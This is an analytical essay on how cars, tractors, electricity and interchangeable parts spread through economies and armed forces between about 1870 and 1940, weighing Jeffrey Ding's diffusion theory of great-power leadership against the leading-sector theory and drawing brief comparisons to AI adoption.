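When the US census first counted motor vehicles, in 1900, it found that 109 manufacturers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars (22% of the total). The industry expected all three to last, and wealthy motorists often owned more than one type, according to IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025).

Steam, electric and gasoline cars all had serious faults. Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* describes steam cars that took up to 20 minutes to start and needed fresh water about every hundred miles. Electric cars were quiet and easy to drive, but the battery made up 40% of the vehicle's weight, and most could go only 40 to 60 miles on a charge. Drivers had to start a gasoline engine with a hand crank, which could kick back and break an arm. In 1908 a woman in Philadelphia driving an electric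 car with a top speed of 17 miles an hour beat a 40-horsepower gasoline car by ten minutes, on a ten-mile course with 25 stops, like a round of shopping and visits.

By then gasoline cars had already won out over steam and electric cars. The trade journal *Motor World* reported in September 1902 that gasoline cars led in output. In 1904 Olds alone made more than 5,000 of them, more than the whole industry's output of steam and electric cars. By 1917 Americans had registered about 3.5 million cars, of which fewer than 50,000 were electric. Stanley, the last major maker of steam cars, built 730 that year.

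Gasoline cars were already ahead of electric cars when the cheap Model T went on sale in 1908 and Cadillac introduced the electric starter in 1912. These two products are often credited with gasoline's success, and they explain why its lead became overwhelming. The early buyers were mostly rich men who wanted to tour the countryside. An electric car could have handled nearly all car trips, since about 98% were shorter than 60 miles, but not the long trips that made a car exciting to own. Gasoline was also on sale across the country because oil companies already had a network for distributing kerosene, while small towns often had no electricity.

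The historian David Kirsch adds that some customers put off buying an electric car because they expected a better battery soon. Edison announced one in 1901 but did not have it properly on the market until 1909. Electric cars also came to cost far more than gasoline cars. In 1913 the average electric car cost $2,800, while a Model T cost a little over $600.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 to test how much the lack of electricity mattered. They found that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance. In a Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they explain that manufacturers chose an engine according to conditions around 1900, when limited access to electricity kept electric cars in the cities. They also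 simulated the grid spreading at the same pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. According to Bakker's summary, *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021), a grid 20 years earlier might have given electric cars 68 to 79% of the market.

The simulation gives the America of 1900 the power lines of 1920, which is a very large change to history. Its result also depends on the assumption that manufacturers and drivers would have responded to that change as they did to real conditions. It is good evidence that the grid mattered, but much weaker evidence for a figure like 79%.

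Economists still disagree about whether the best type of car won. Brian Arthur argued that a small early lead can lock a market into an inferior technology. Stephen Margolis replied that if another type had served drivers much better, entrepreneurs would have profited by switching them to it. Either way, competition among more than a hundred manufacturers ended with almost everyone buying the same kind of engine.

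### The Selden patent

One group of companies tried to control the whole American car industry through a patent. George Selden, a patent lawyer in Rochester, New York, saw an engine by the American inventor George Brayton at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 and designed a vehicle around a modified version. He applied for a patent in 1879, then delayed the grant until 1895 by repeatedly amending the application. Because American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of the grant, the delay moved Selden's monopoly from a period when nobody could sell cars to the one in which the industry took off.

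American Heritage's *Nice Work If You Can Keep It* (2026) reports that Selden sold the patent in 1899 for $10,000 and a fifth of any royalties. The buyers were Wall Street investors behind the Electric Vehicle Company, which was trying to build fleets of electric taxis in the big cities. The purchase gave the company a claim on every gasoline car in the country.

The Electric Vehicle Company sued Winton, then the leading car manufacturer, which fought the case before settling. In 1903 about 30 manufacturers formed the Association of Licensed Automobile Manufacturers and agreed to pay 1.25% of the retail price of each car. A fifth of the money went to Selden, two-fifths to the Electric Vehicle Company, and two-fifths to the association, which used its share to sue unlicensed manufacturers. Manufacturers that had feared Selden's patent now saw it as a way to keep out competitors.

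Henry Ford applied for a license in 1903. The association turned him down, mainly because it thought his company only assembled parts that others had made. Ford built cars anyway and publicly promised to protect his customers if anyone sued them. The association sued him, and in 1909 a judge upheld the patent.

The appeals court reversed that decision in January 1911. Judge Noyes, in *Columbia Motor Car Co. v. C. A. Duerr & Co* (1911), went through Selden's claim piece by piece and found that the carriage, the clutch, the gearing and the engine all existed before 1879. Combining them was not new either. Brayton had already used his engine to drive launches, and in about 1874 it had powered a streetcar that carried passengers on a half-mile test track near Providence. A patent on every vehicle with this general type of engine would therefore have been invalid.

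The patent was valid only if it was limited to Selden's version of Brayton's engine. That engine burned its fuel gradually as it entered the cylinder, so the pressure stayed about the same. Otto's engine took in the whole charge, compressed it and fired it all at once. Noyes considered this a real difference in how the engines worked. Ford and nearly everyone else used Otto's type, so they owed Selden no royalties.

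The industry stayed open partly because Selden had copied an engine other than Otto's. Noyes wrote that if Selden had seen the advantages of Otto's engine and adapted it, "his patent would cover the modern automobile." A victory for Selden's side would still have been brief, since the patent had less than two years to run.

The patent may not have held the industry back much even while it was in force. IPWatchdog's *The patent 'troll' fables of the automobile industry* (2016) puts Ford's legal costs in the company's first year at less than 0.9% of its car sales, and notes that Ford became the country's largest car manufacturer in 1906, during the lawsuit against it. The article defends patents in general, and Ford's success does not prove that smaller firms were unharmed, but the number of new firms supports the article's main point.

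### From 272 car makers to nine

In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) traced every company that sold cars to the American public from 1895 to 1966. New companies kept entering throughout the Selden dispute, including 82 in 1907. The number of companies peaked at 272 in 1909, then fell almost every year while car sales grew rapidly. By 1941, only nine were left. An average of 15 companies a year still entered between 1911 and 1922, but only 15 entered in total from 1923 to 1966.

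Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's cars in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler together made over 80%.

Klepper explains the shakeout by the way research pays off. In his model, firm i's cost per car in period t is

c_it = c_t − a_i·g(r_it) + ε_it

Here c_t is a basic cost that all firms share, r_it is what the firm spends on improving its methods, and a_i is how good it is at finding improvements. The function g gives the resulting saving, which grows more slowly as the firm spends more. ε_it is bad luck, such as a badly run plant. The saving applies to every car the firm makes, so cutting the cost of a car by $10 is worth $1,000 to a firm that makes 100 cars and $1 million to one that makes 100,000. The larger firm can therefore afford to spend far more on finding savings. As it finds them, the price of cars falls until small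 firms lose money and newcomers stay away.

The model also assumes that every firm can copy a rival's improvement one period later, at no cost. A few large firms take over anyway, because by then they have found the next improvement. This is a problem for the premise that a technology which spreads widely has no single winner. Early entrants in Klepper's model have a strong advantage even though knowledge spreads quickly, whereas Horowitz expected fast diffusion to leave little first-mover advantage.

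Entering the car industry early helped companies more than entering first. Of the companies that formed the core of General Motors, Olds entered in 1901, Cadillac in 1902 and Buick in 1903. Ford also entered in 1903, and Chrysler grew out of two companies founded in 1904 and 1906. Before any of them, 69 companies had entered between 1895 and 1900. The lead still changed after three companies came to dominate, when Ford lost it in 1927 after holding it for two decades.

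The winners were also unusually close together. In 1928 companies from the Detroit area made 15 of the 18 leading makes. Klepper attributes this largely to chance, because four very successful early companies were there and their employees left to start others. Walter Chrysler, for example, had been president of Buick. *Scaling Production*, a later study, argues that Detroit already led by 1903 because its companies had worked out how to manufacture cars in quantity. The two accounts differ over timing and luck, but both attribute Detroit's advantage to knowing how to make cars, although it was not the first place to make them.

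### Tractors and horses

The car industry shows how engine makers competed, but farms are better for measuring how users adopted the engine, because the census counted both tractors and the animals they replaced. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) assembled the American figures in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
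|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1960 (farms: 1959) | 72% | 31% | 97% |

How fast tractors spread depends on whether one counts farms or pulling power. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied almost two-thirds of the pulling power, because large farms bought them first and each could do the work of many horses. About four-fifths of the farms with tractors that year also kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode treat this as a matter of replacing equipment. A farmer with a healthy team had little reason to get rid of it, much as a factory owner had little reason to scrap a working steam engine. As tractors spread, they also affected the price of horses and feed, which changed the cost of keeping a team.

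As tractors spread, the cropland needed to feed American horses and mules fell from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year. That equals the work of about 1.7 million full-time workers, nearly a quarter of the number still employed on farms. Farmers also changed their farms to suit the tractor. In one early survey in the Dakotas, 44% of those who bought one took on more land, by an average of 139 acres.

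Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* reproduces the tractor's slow start and later surge, as recorded in the census, without any of the obstacles economists have often blamed for slow adoption, such as poor credit or lack of information. In its model, farmers can rent whatever they need and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, land and labor each year. Adoption is slow at first partly because tractors kept improving, so a tractor in 1920 was worth less to a farmer than one in 1940. The other reason is that horses needed more labor than tractors, but labor stayed cheap for a long time. Farm wages, after inflation, were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractor sales took off.

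Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's numbers to match the historical record, so its good fit shows that the delay can be explained without obstacles, but doesn't rule them out. They also take the improvement of tractors as given. Gross (2016) examines that improvement in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* and finds that many farmers were waiting for a tractor they could use.

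The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, was small and cheap and had about 75% of American tractor sales by the early 1920s. It could plow and help harvest wheat, but it sat too low to drive through a field of growing corn without ruining the crop. International Harvester's Farmall, on sale from 1925, stood higher, had wheels that farmers could set to fit the rows, and could power the equipment it towed. County records show that between 1925 and 1930 tractors spread fastest where farmers grew wheat, but after 1930 the new design helped them spread fastest where farmers grew corn. Gross checked that farm size, credit, New Deal aid and the Dust Bowl did not account for the pattern.

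International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the Farmall tractor, and only the company's president saved it. Ford seems to have had no similar project, and the Farmall overtook the Fordson in 1927 or 1928. Ford lost its three-quarters share of the market within a few years to a more versatile design, which is the kind of reversal people mean when they say latecomers can catch up. Gross estimates that if early tractors had suited corn farms as well as wheat farms, the Midwest would have had about 26% more of them in 1930.

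### Whether the engine is a general-purpose technology

Like the tractor, the engine became more general as it developed. In 1870 it was a stationary machine with a fairly narrow group of buyers. By 1920 it was moving people and goods by road, water and air, and pulling plows. It had kept improving and had prompted inventions from gearboxes to gasoline refining, so it clearly meets two of the three usual tests for a general-purpose technology. It is doubtful whether it meets the third, which is having enough different uses.

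Scholars disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Lipsey and his co-authors list the combustion engine, the motor vehicle and the airplane, whereas Ding and Dafoe do not count aircraft. A 2005 survey of such technologies by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau concentrates on electricity and information technology, which they considered probably the two most important so far.

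Whether the combustion engine has enough uses to qualify as a general-purpose technology depends partly on what counts as a use. It fails the test, as the screw does, if its only use is turning a shaft, but it passes easily if plowing and flying count as different uses. Electricity qualifies either way, because it also provides light, heat and communication. The engine is therefore better described as a narrower general-purpose technology than electricity, important mostly in transport and farming. AI that writes software, reads scans and answers customers has a variety of uses closer to electricity's, so the engine is the weaker comparison on this point.

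### Which country led

Leadership in car making passed from Germany to France and then to the United States. Benz and Daimler built the first practical gasoline cars in Germany, but French companies did more to turn the car into an industry, at first with Daimler engines they built under license. In 1903 France made about 30,000 cars, roughly half the world's output. The United States overtook it within two or three years, and by the late 1920s American factories made more than four-fifths of the world's motor vehicles.

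In 1950 Japan made about 32,000 vehicles, most of them trucks, while the United States made about eight million. In 1980 Japan made 11 million and passed the United States. China has been the largest producer since 2009. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses this history to ask who "won" the automobile race. It notes that Benz and Ford grew rich and their companies survive, but that Toyota and Tesla became just as important and every developed country has cars.

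That is a fair description of the long run, and it counts against the idea that whoever invents a technology keeps the lead. But the United States, which was neither the inventor nor the first large producer, then led for about 75 years, long enough to count as permanent for most practical purposes.

Japan caught up by protecting its own carmakers as well as by copying foreign products. Ford and General Motors opened assembly plants in Japan in the 1920s and soon dominated the market. In 1936 the Japanese government, with strong support from the army, passed a law that reserved large-scale production for companies under Japanese control. Toyota and Nissan received the first licenses, and by 1939 both American firms had stopped building cars there.

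## Industrial rivalry between the United States, Germany and Britain

Every industrial country eventually had electric factories and cars, but some got them sooner or gained more from them. The ranking of the great economic powers changed over the same decades. In 1870 Britain was the most productive large economy in the world, and Germany was not yet a single state. By 1914 American output per person had passed Britain's, and German companies led British ones in several new industries. Nobody had a monopoly on the main technologies of the period, so economists and political scientists have looked for other reasons why some countries pulled ahead.

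### Two theories of economic leadership

The older view is the leading-sector theory. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles around 1800 or chemicals and electrical equipment around 1900. A country whose firms dominate such an industry earns unusually high profits until others learn to copy them, and the theory holds that these profits make it the leading power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner described the path to leadership as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a phrase that also appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. American fears of Japan in the 1980s followed the same reasoning. Policymakers thought Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*).

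Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, proposed an alternative to the leading-sector theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy, wherever the technology was invented. If he is right, a rising country's growth should come decades after the invention and from many industries at once, rather than early and from a few industries, as the leading-sector theory implies.

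In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European economic policy institute, Ding said he wanted to know how new technology could have put Britain ahead, if technology was the main cause. He said he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate his book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in the journal *Asia Policy*, where Ding also replies.

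### German chemicals and American machine tools

The years from 1870 to 1914 are a good test of the leading-sector theory, because Germany led in the new industries. Its firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914, and Siemens and AEG were among the four largest makers of electrical machinery. German universities trained research chemists, whom companies hired for their laboratories. According to the theory, Germany should have taken Britain's place, but the United States did, although Ding told The Wire China that the United States was "very far from the scientific research frontier."

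Ding treats manufacturing with interchangeable parts, rather than electricity or the combustion engine, as the decisive technology of this period. It depended on better machine tools, which are powered devices, such as lathes, that cut metal or wood to shape. If they cut accurately enough, any copy of a part fits any copy of the product, and workers no longer have to file each piece by hand. American factories made sewing machines, farm machinery and bicycles this way. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen write in the roundtable that, even in chemicals, Ding thinks the United States gained more than Germany by using basic processes across many industries.

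Electricity came too late to explain the American rise before 1914, because most factory machinery did not yet run on it. Ding's main case therefore offers little evidence about electricity itself, though it supports the idea that wide use matters more than invention. The US Army paid for much of the early work on interchangeable parts at its armories in Springfield and Harpers Ferry, because it wanted muskets that soldiers could repair with spare parts. Machinists then took the methods to private firms, which spread them for profit.

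Ding gives much of the credit to "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools and training that teach more people to work with a general-purpose technology. For machine tools, those people were mechanical engineers. From 1862 the federal government gave the states land to fund colleges that taught engineering and agriculture, and private technical institutes trained more engineers. Manufacturers and engineering societies also agreed on standard screw sizes, so one company's parts could fit another's machines. In Ding's view, having many competent engineers in ordinary factories did more for the economy than having the best scientists.

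Productivity figures fit this account less well. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright put total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing at 0.7% a year from 1889 to 1909. The British rate before 1914 was 0.6%. Stephen Broadberry, another economic historian, estimated that American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and that the ratio had changed little by 1913.

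Much of the American gain on Britain before 1914 must therefore have come from outside manufacturing, for example as people left farms for more productive work. Total factor productivity leaves out the benefit of giving each worker more machinery, so Ding could still be right about why American factories were ahead. But if those factories were already so far ahead in 1870, the spread of machine tools explains only part of why the American economy as a whole overtook Britain's a generation later.

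### Electric factories in three countries

David and Wright focus mainly on the 1920s, when electricity did make a large difference. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast in it, and growth that pops up in scattered places, like mushrooms. American manufacturing in the 1920s followed the yeast pattern, with productivity growing faster than in the previous decade in 13 of its 14 main branches. The exception, transportation equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the previous decade. One would expect this pattern under Ding's theory but not under the leading-sector theory.

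They then ask whether the same thing happened abroad.

| Country | Earlier growth in manufacturing productivity, per year | Growth as factories electrified | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–1919) | 5.3% (1919–1929) | just under 2% (1929–1937) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–1920) | 4.3% (1920–1930) | 2.2% (1930–1938) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) | |

If productivity grows 5.3% a year, the same labor and capital produce about two-thirds more after ten years, compared with about a fifth more at 1.9%. The Japanese row is the least certain, because an older set of estimates shows productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer the newer figures, which account for changes in working hours and in how heavily factories used their machines.

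Japan caught up quickly by using borrowed technology. By 1930 its factories had moved further toward electric power than American ones, partly because many small workshops went straight from hand work to electric motors without ever buying a steam engine. In the 1920s a Swedish match company drove Japanese matches out of foreign markets, and two large Japanese firms set out to dominate the remaining domestic market. The small match factories survived by buying German-designed machines that a small electric motor could run.

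Britain started electrifying late because it had many small, separate power companies. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think followers can move this fast because they don't have to repeat the pioneer's mistakes.

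But British factories gained much less than American ones from the change. Employers in both countries had good reason to save labor, since manufacturing labor costs rose by about 4.5% a year in each between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience running factories with expensive workers, and that American schools suited the new factories better. High schools had expanded just before the 1920s. Employers wanted people who could read, calculate and learn one routine after another, and didn't need the schools to teach electrical skills. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and no new system of technical schooling replaced them.

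This supports Ding's emphasis on education, though he stresses engineers and they stress ordinary factory workers. It also shows that fast adoption is not enough to make a country the leader. From about 1908 to 1938, manufacturing productivity grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States, at 2.9% a year against 2.5%, but Japan had started so far behind that it was still much poorer at the end.

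### Japan's second challenge

By the late 1980s Japan was rich, and its companies led in semiconductors and consumer electronics. According to the leading-sector theory, it was well placed to overtake the United States, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding notes that Japan's total factor productivity grew about as fast as America's in industries that made information technology, but far more slowly in industries that used it heavily. He concludes that Japan fell behind because computers changed less of its economy.

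David Kang, another member of the roundtable, thinks population and politics explain more. He argues that Japan had too few people for its economy ever to match America's, and that its governments avoided reforms for decades. Its economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. If it had grown by 3% a year, it would have been nearly twice as large in 2019 as it actually was.

Ding replies that he is comparing economic efficiency as well as size, and that the challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. These figures can't be on the same basis, because Japan had about half as many people, so at 85% of American output per person its economy would have been a little over 40% as large. The 71% reflects the exchange rate of 1995, when the yen was unusually strong. Kang is therefore right that Japan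 was far from matching the United States in total output, but population doesn't explain why Japan's heavy users of computers did so much worse than its computer makers.

Ding also tested his theory on a larger group of countries, using data from 1995 to 2020. He found that countries with stronger training in software engineering tended to make wider use of computers. The larger sample helps because his historical evidence covers only three industrial revolutions and a handful of great powers. But a country with many computers also has more reason to train programmers, so computer use could be driving the training. The test also covers only the step from skills to adoption, so the claim that wide adoption leads to economic leadership still rests on the historical cases.

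### Whether governments can use the theory

Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but doubts that the theory helps anyone plan. Governments can't be sure which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If green energy spread more widely than AI, for example, a country might need quite different schools and institutions. The gains also take decades to arrive, far longer than most politicians will wait. Drezner adds that the book leaves out politics, although the spread of a technology creates losers who may try to stop it.

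In a related criticism, Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which institutions will work, because otherwise he can point to any country that succeeded and conclude that its institutions must have been good. They also think he pays too little attention to foreign suppliers and to governments that deliberately block a technology. They ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, which could make a large supply of trained people less important to its spread.

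Ding accepts part of this. The institutions have varied, from evening lectures for mechanics in Britain to computer science degrees in the United States, and he doesn't have a formula for them. He suggests that decentralized education systems may adapt faster. He also thinks governments neglect diffusion partly because its benefits are spread thinly over many industries, while a policy that favors one industry creates a small group of winners with a strong reason to lobby for it.

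To identify technologies in advance, he points to Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many fields adopt a technology's vocabulary in their patents. This answer is weak because patent studies have disagreed even about electricity. He replies more convincingly that governments can use the theory to learn what to avoid. For instance, a country that turns away foreign engineering students reduces its supply of people who can put a new technology to use.

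### Secrecy, schools and the United States and China

In this history, countries could be industrial rivals without being in an arms race. Britain lost its lead although nobody had denied it electric motors or machine tools, and the loss mattered for its power in the world. But a country could improve its position without making its rivals' factories worse. Secrecy was often unnecessary too. Ford publicized how its assembly lines worked, and other American manufacturers copied them in the 1920s while Ford was still the largest carmaker.

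Being first in a narrow field can still matter in war. Shortly before 1914, German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, which let Germany keep producing explosives after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile. Ding's book is about economic leadership, so it doesn't show that a government can safely ignore who leads in such a field.

Ding infers that the United States is better placed than China in AI. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that China is better at producing new AI than at spreading it, citing the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. He thinks central direction can work for building high-speed railways but works badly for a technology that millions of small businesses must adapt to their own needs. He also thinks the United States puts too much effort into stopping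 inventions from leaking to China. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends teaching AI engineering through community colleges and certificate programs.

His objection to American export controls on advanced chips is less convincing than his case for schools. Companies need chips to run AI as well as to develop it, so a shortage could slow AI's spread through China's economy.

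The American lead in adoption may also be temporary. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new American code in the programming language Python, and that the lead over other countries is shrinking. The study covers only programming on GitHub, and many Chinese programmers use other sites. Experienced programmers received nearly all of the gain in output, as one would expect if skill matters as much as Ding thinks. But if other countries are catching up by using tools that American companies largely developed, they are doing what Japan's match factories did with German machines.

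## How armed forces took up electricity and engines

Companies developed electric power and the combustion engine mainly for civilian customers, and armed forces adopted both later. By 1918 the large armies and navies depended on them for communication, supply and gunnery. A technology can therefore spread through commerce and still change how countries fight. It is harder to determine how fast this happens and which armed forces gain most.

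Ding and Dafoe apply the economists' account of electricity to war, treating the branches of the armed forces like industries. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect war decades after its invention, through many modest uses rather than one decisive weapon. They also expect it to strengthen armed forces indirectly, because more productive factories can supply more weapons.

### Searchlights, guns and radio

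The French used electric searchlights to watch the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870–71, and other countries soon followed, using searchlights to guard harbors and forts at night. At sea, gun crews had aimed and fired separately until electric circuits let one officer fire all the guns at once with a single trigger, after the range had been calculated in a central room. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet had this system, which helped the new dreadnought battleships shoot accurately at long range.

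Communications changed the most. The British fleet had radio in 1900, and the Russians jammed Japanese naval signals in 1904. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German ships and submarines by their radio traffic. British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

Ding and Dafoe trace how long some of these uses took to become standard.

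| Use | First introduced | First used in war | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electrically powered machine guns in armies | 1950s (United States) | Vietnam War | 1960s (United States) |

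The machine guns exaggerate the delay. They were miniguns, which use an electric motor to spin several barrels. The minigun was a new weapon, so armies had not spent 80 years failing to copy the navy. Radio is a better example. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British navy took 26 years from then to build a working network, and the German air force took 50 to equip itself fully, although there were no airplanes for the first 15 of those years.

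The delay was partly due to officers who disliked how the technology weakened their authority. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully. Captains at sea had been nearly independent, and radio let superiors on land give them orders. Armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people. Ding and Dafoe note in the published version of their study that, shortly before the war, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, when equally skilled civilians could make about $100.

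Civilian industry also influenced military equipment. Until 1898 the US Army chose direct current for its coastal forts, although American utilities were moving to alternating current. Running separate power systems became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

### Death rays and radar

Many people expected electricity to produce a weapon that would win wars by itself. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine so deadly that it would bring peace to the world. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything within hundreds of miles and make guns obsolete. Experts could also be too pessimistic. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and had long pressed the navy to use electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness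 whatever."

In the 1930s the British Air Ministry heard rumors that Germany had a death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether such a weapon could work. He thought it unlikely and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead. Hertz had shown in 1888 that objects reflect these waves, but radar became important in war only around 1940. The American office for wartime research then spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and on ways to defeat it, more than on anything else.

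These failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who says exactly how AI will change war. There is less reason to rule out a decisive weapon, because H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel and was broadly right.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

If armed forces depend on civilian industry for a general-purpose technology, those in countries with stronger industry should adopt it more fully. Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. Russia was a great power with a large army, but it produced far less electricity than Britain. They calculate that Russian output per person reached Britain's 1910 level only in 1930.

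The Russian military had tried hard to make up for this. It trained scientists, paid for research, subsidized Russian companies and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment. It did well in one narrow field, electrically fired sea mines, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian factories could not replace them.

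Ding and Dafoe's main example of the result is the Battle of Tannenberg, where a German army surrounded a Russian one in East Prussia in late August 1914 and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt radio messages properly, so the Germans learned where the Russian forces were marching. Two American writers on military communications, one of them a former chief signal officer, blamed the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication."

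Russia was poorer than Britain in most ways, so its military might have been slow to adopt any new technology. Ding and Dafoe check this against submarines, which appeared in the same period and also changed war, but had few civilian uses and were not a general-purpose technology. If poverty or conservative officers explained the Russian lag in electrical equipment, Russia should have lagged about as far in submarines.

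Despite its weak industry, Russia entered the First World War with 18 submarines, and it had launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. In the Baltic Sea, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a country with weak industry can train the few specialists submarines need, but not enough people to use electricity throughout its armed forces.

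The comparison is ingenious, but one pair of countries cannot show very much. Submarines of the time ran on batteries and electric motors when submerged, so they are a poor control for dependence on electrical industry. Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines, and the war cut off that supply as well.

The comparison also mixes two services, since submarines belonged to the navy and Tannenberg was an army battle. The Russian navy was better at radio than the army. In August 1914 it recovered German naval codebooks from a stranded cruiser, the *Magdeburg*, and gave one to Britain. That codebook became a foundation of the codebreaking that Ding and Dafoe count as a British strength. Some of the gap they describe may therefore be between Russia's army and its navy. The defeat at Tannenberg also had other causes, including poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. At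 about the same time, other Russian armies were defeating Austria-Hungary in Galicia.

Britain does not fit the theory well. The largest electrical manufacturers in 1914 were American and German, and British factories were slow to electrify. If a strong civilian industry were the main advantage, the American and German armed forces should have been ahead of Britain's. But the British navy led in firing its guns electrically, and the US Navy was slow to accept radio even though its country had the strongest electrical industry in the world. Britain did have Marconi's company, a leading maker of radio equipment, so strength in the branch of industry that an armed force needs may matter more than the strength of the electrical industry as a whole.

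Ding and Dafoe also looked at more than 8,000 men in the county of Middlesex who appealed against conscription during the war. Among those who argued that their civilian work was more useful to the country, there were far more electrical workers than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. This shows that the war effort needed electricians. The appeals are weak evidence about submarines, which Britain built mostly elsewhere.

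The Russian case makes it plausible that a country needs some minimum of electrical industry and trained people before its armed forces can use electricity widely. But Britain's armed forces were ahead of those of countries with stronger electrical industries in using it, which suggests that more industry doesn't always mean a better-equipped military.

### Trucks that armies could requisition

Britain began subsidizing trucks for military use because it feared a shortage of horses. In a war, the army could take thousands of horses from London's bus companies, but motor buses were replacing them. According to Commercial Motor's *Some Military Motor Vehicle History*, this worry led the War Office to introduce a trial subsidy for privately owned vehicles in 1907. Under the 1911 terms, an owner received £8 or £12 at the start and £15 a year, and had to hand over the truck in an emergency. Germany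 was ahead, with 825 subsidized trucks by early 1913, according to Commercial Motor's *In the Service of the Government*.

The army wanted all trucks to have the same controls and as many interchangeable parts as possible, so that any driver could drive any of them and repair units could carry fewer spares. In 1912 it published detailed specifications for two sizes. Hauliers found the resulting trucks poorly suited to ordinary work, and the War Office ended up buying many of them itself, according to Commercial Motor's *Chariots of Modern Warfare*.

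The British army owned only 80 trucks in August 1914. The subsidy list raised the number to 900, and other requisitioned vehicles brought the total sent to war to 1,061, according to Historic Roadways' *The Invisible Corps*. One company received 71 requisitioned trucks and had to leave about a quarter of them behind because they were unfit for service overseas. *Trucks*, an account of German army transport in 1914, estimates that Germany requisitioned about 2,000 of its 9,639 registered trucks that year and left the rest to avoid shortages at home.

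By the end of the First World War, the British army had about 120,000 motor vehicles, including some 50,000 trucks. In 1924 the war secretary told Parliament that practically all its trucks had a commercial chassis (Hansard, *Motor Vehicles*, 1924). Army War College's *Motor Transport in Campaign* (1916), a study by American staff officers, found that the armies in Europe had given up on special military types and that the trucks already common in a region worked best there. The officers expected armies to get a truck good enough for the front when farmers got one that could carry crops out of a field.

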